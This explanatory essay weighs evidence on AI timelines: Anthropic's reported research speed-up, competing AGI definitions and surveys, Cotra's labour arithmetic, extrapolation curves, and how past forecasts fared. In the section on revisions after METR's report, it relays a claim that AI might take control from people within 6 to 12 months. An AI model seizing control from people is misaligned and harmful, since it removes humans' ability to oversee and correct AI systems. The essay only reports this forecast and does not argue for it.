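AI progress has sped up before without continuing to accelerate. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, around when developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and began to rely more on reinforcement learning. These changes sped up progress, but its speed didn't rise by another 90% each year after that. Coding agents could also produce a one-time speedup, because once AI writes nearly all of a company's code, handing over the rest can't produce the same gain again.

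Some signs point to more than a one-time change. METR thinks AI's contribution grew over the year, and some of the growth rates it examined had risen again recently. The reported productivity of Anthropic's staff doubled within months, though it is hard to give those polls much weight. All of this would also happen if the company were still learning to use the models it already had, even if the models themselves did not improve.

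To separate these explanations, Anthropic could give two similar teams the same research problems and computing power, but have one use its newest model and the other use last year's. If both teams improved the next model equally, recent gains would owe more to people learning to use AI than to better AI. If the team with the newer model did better, better AI would be speeding up research. Anthropic would then have to repeat the comparison with later models, because they might not bring a further advantage. Progress would keep accelerating only if each new model sped up research enough to outweigh its growing difficulty.

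## What do forecasters conclude from this evidence?

Without such comparisons, forecasters have to judge for themselves whether progress will keep accelerating, and their forecasts differ by decades. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, think AI will probably be able to replace AI companies' human researchers in 2027. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert put AGI at 2050. The two groups forecast different events, and new evidence may also explain part of the gap, since the first forecast dates from November 2026 and the second from that spring.

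### What has to happen, and by when?

Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how likely it is that more than half of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and, if they do, in what year. The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional of 2025 in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each job, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

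The median expert gave an 80% chance of agreement before 2100. If agreement comes by then, the experts' median forecasts are a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Including the 20% chance of no agreement this century lowers the chance by 2050 to roughly 40% (80% × 50%) and moves the 50% date to the late 2050s. Superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting world events, gave the same 80% and a median year of 2047.

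Metaculus, a forecasting website, instead asks when a single system will pass every test on a list, including a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, according to Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a betting market that copies the criteria. In March 2026, about 1,800 forecasters gave an estimate of September 2032, according to a copy of the Metaculus page at Longterm Wiki. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* finds the criteria too strict because they include robotics, which lags behind, so AI might do most remote jobs before it meets them. It also finds them too loose because they don't require long projects or new scientific ideas, so a system could meet them and be little help in automating research.

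The AI Futures Project asks when AI companies could do without people. It says an "automated coder" exists once a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) gave mid-2028 as forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for this milestone. The "superhuman AI researcher" that Lifland and colleagues expect in 2027 is a higher standard, because a company would have to prefer relying on AI alone to having the world's best human researchers without any AI.

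By March 2028, OpenAI aims to build an AI researcher that can advance deep learning, according to The Indian Express. The target has no probability attached. It also doesn't require the system to work without people, so OpenAI could reach it before any AI designs its own successor.

Definitions explain only some of the disagreement. Lifland and colleagues also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI is close to this, but its experts gave AGI only about a 20% chance of arriving by 2039 (80% × 25%). Zvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* gives the reasoning behind the earlier dates, which is that a company with superhuman AI researchers can use them to build better AI, so the other abilities follow quickly. Someone who expects improvements to fade has no reason to accept that the other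 abilities will follow quickly.

### What forecasters make of missing proof

The Forecasting Research Institute asks its panelists when the panel will agree that AGI exists. A panelist who is sure that AGI will exist in 2029, but expects experts to argue about it until 2034, should therefore answer 2034. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* criticises the institute for asking people to predict what other panelists will say. One reader replied that researchers often use such questions because they encourage honest answers.

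The answer to a second Metaculus question, about a weaker form of general AI, would be 2029. Metaculus's *When will the first artificial general intelligence system be devised* accepts either a direct demonstration or a confident, credible statement from the developers. If people dispute the claim, the question's author and two AI experts vote on it. The answer is the date when somebody first publicly described the system, however long the dispute lasts.

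The AI Futures Project estimates how much AI speeds up research and extends the trend, rather than waiting for someone to demonstrate a superhuman system. It treats the lack of such a system today as a gap that AI is closing at a measurable rate.

Many academics conclude instead that current methods lack something. *Startups and academics clash* (Barfield, 2025) reports a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in which over three-quarters of respondents thought that "scaling up current approaches" was unlikely to produce AGI. The survey was run before most of the results that now matter. It also didn't ask when AGI would arrive, and someone can agree that bigger models won't be enough and still expect AGI soon if researchers or AI systems find what is missing.

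### Revisions after METR's report

METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed led several people to move their forecasts earlier. Eli Lifland's median forecast for a superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027. According to Zvi, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano said AI might take control from people within 6 to 12 months. Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He thinks many of these people should have revised their forecasts months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already described their own acceleration.

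Inc. Russia reports that in late November Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65% in response to results in mathematics and physics, including the Riemann proof.

Cotra explains why doubling the pace of progress would require a much larger increase in research labour. Suppose half of a company's progress comes from using more computation in training and half from better algorithms. If computation keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the total (0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2). If research depends equally on labour and on chips for experiments, tripling its speed with the same chips takes nine times as much labour (3² = 9). Since faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, Cotra guesses that AI must now be making Anthropic's researchers about ten times as fast.

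Thomas Kwa's rule gave only 3.5 for a doubling because it left out her first step. Her answer is close to the twelvefold gain in Anthropic's informal staff polls, but it depends heavily on her assumptions. If algorithms accounted for two-thirds of progress, they would have to improve only 2.5 times as fast, which would take about six times the labour. She adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

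### Testing the extrapolations to 2027

Lifland and colleagues reached their forecast by several routes:

| What they extrapolate | Superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| AI's skill at choosing what research to do, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| The share of Anthropic's research at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| The growing speed-up from each extra point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
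| Staff's own estimates of their speed-up, growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Their full model, restricted to futures that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of the methods depend on about a year of data from one company, and the first method is a simplified version of the last.

Anthropic's automation figures show how much the choice of curve matters. If the share of work that Claude led was exactly 1% in February 2026 (Anthropic says less than 1%) and 26% in August, three simple curves pass through both points:

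| Curve | Months after August 2026 until 50% | Months until 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| S-shaped (logistic) | 1.8 | 5.5 |
| Straight line | 5.8 | 15.4 |

So the share would reach 90% in October 2026, early in 2027 or in November 2027. According to thezvi, Benjamin Todd's own extrapolation of the company's data suggests that Claude would lead its research by mid-2027, and that the research would perhaps be close to fully automated by the end of that year. But a person still supervises the tasks that Claude "leads". No work was fully autonomous in August, so nobody can fit a growth curve for full autonomy. The trend would also break if the remaining tasks, such as choosing research questions, were harder to hand over than the earlier ones.

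The full model has a different weakness because it depends on an estimate that may be too high. In August, even its most aggressive version gave less than a 4% chance that AI would speed up progress by a factor of at least 1.7 by November. Lifland and colleagues infer a speed-up of 1.7 from METR's report, so they kept only the simulated futures that matched it. That is reasonable if the estimate is right, but METR wouldn't be surprised if overall progress was only 1.3 times the old rate. If AI caused 80% of that increase, its speed-up would be 1.24 (1 + 0.8 × 0.3).

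The date also depends on how quickly the speed-up has grown. When Lifland and colleagues also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, their model gave later dates. A rise from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is large, but a rise to 1.24 is too small to show much of a trend. Lifland and colleagues considered several reasons why their model did not predict the acceleration, but reached no strong conclusion.

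Time horizons aren't a firmer basis for forecasts. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had already looked for alternatives because nobody knows how long a horizon an AI needs to replace a software engineer, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that work inside AI companies contradicts the charts. He calculates that AI's time horizon on real tasks, meaning the length of task at which it succeeds 80% of the time, is about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. An estimate based on benchmark scores is 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure. If real-task horizons doubled every four months, they would grow 33-fold in about 20 months, so the gap would only delay a 2027 forecast to 2028 or 2029. The growth rate therefore matters more than the gap, and Naam finds that OpenAI's real-task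 horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the charts predict.

That is the best evidence against a 2027 date, though it covers only a few months. Researchers may also give a better model harder tasks of the same length, which would hide some of its improvement. Naam adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks, so the exact figure is uncertain. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in training computation, but not in every other input. If spending is the main cause, the acceleration will last only as long as spending keeps growing fast enough.

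### How earlier forecasts fared

Forecasters have often underestimated how well AI would do on tests. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts in the field 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute (2025). In its spring 2026 survey, the institute asked for the length of the longest software task that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The record at the time was 1.5 hours, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos.

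The same experts gave 2030 as the median year for eight-hour tasks. Getting there from 1.5 hours requires the record to double about every 20 months, but it had already doubled once before they finished answering. Their forecast for this measure now looks too slow. That doesn't mean the 2050 forecast for AGI is equally wrong, because the institute's definition requires AGI to do nearly everything in every office job.

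Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts did somewhat better, and leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Advances that the leaders expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) seems to contradict him, because only one of the five predictions it had settled by September came true. The failed predictions include Geoffrey Hinton's about radiologists and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. But the ledger covers the most prominent predictions and counts those that come true late as failures. Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code by 2025 failed, but his company, Anthropic, says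 Claude passed that level there in September 2026.

Progress has also been slower than in *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025). It describes AI going from automated coding to superintelligence during 2027, the year they considered most likely, though their median dates were later. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the events it places in 2027 would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. A preliminary update in July raised the figure to about 75%, which would move those events to between August 2027 and November 2028.

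The results behind these averages vary widely. Second Thoughts pointed out that AI's speed-up of research was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted. AI companies' revenue later overtook the prediction. By November, Lifland and colleagues estimated that the speed-up was five months ahead of the scenario. Going from far behind to ahead within a year would be very sudden, so some of the change may come from measuring the speed-up differently.

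The AI Futures Project has moved its dates both earlier and later as a result. In December 2025, its *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put full coding automation three to five years later than the group's earlier models had. A major reason was that the group now expected less help from AI before that point. METR's report suggests that this change in expectations was in the wrong direction. If later measurements show a smaller speed-up, the dates should move later again.

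Anthropic predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* restates this prediction as a testable claim and judges it unlikely to come true.
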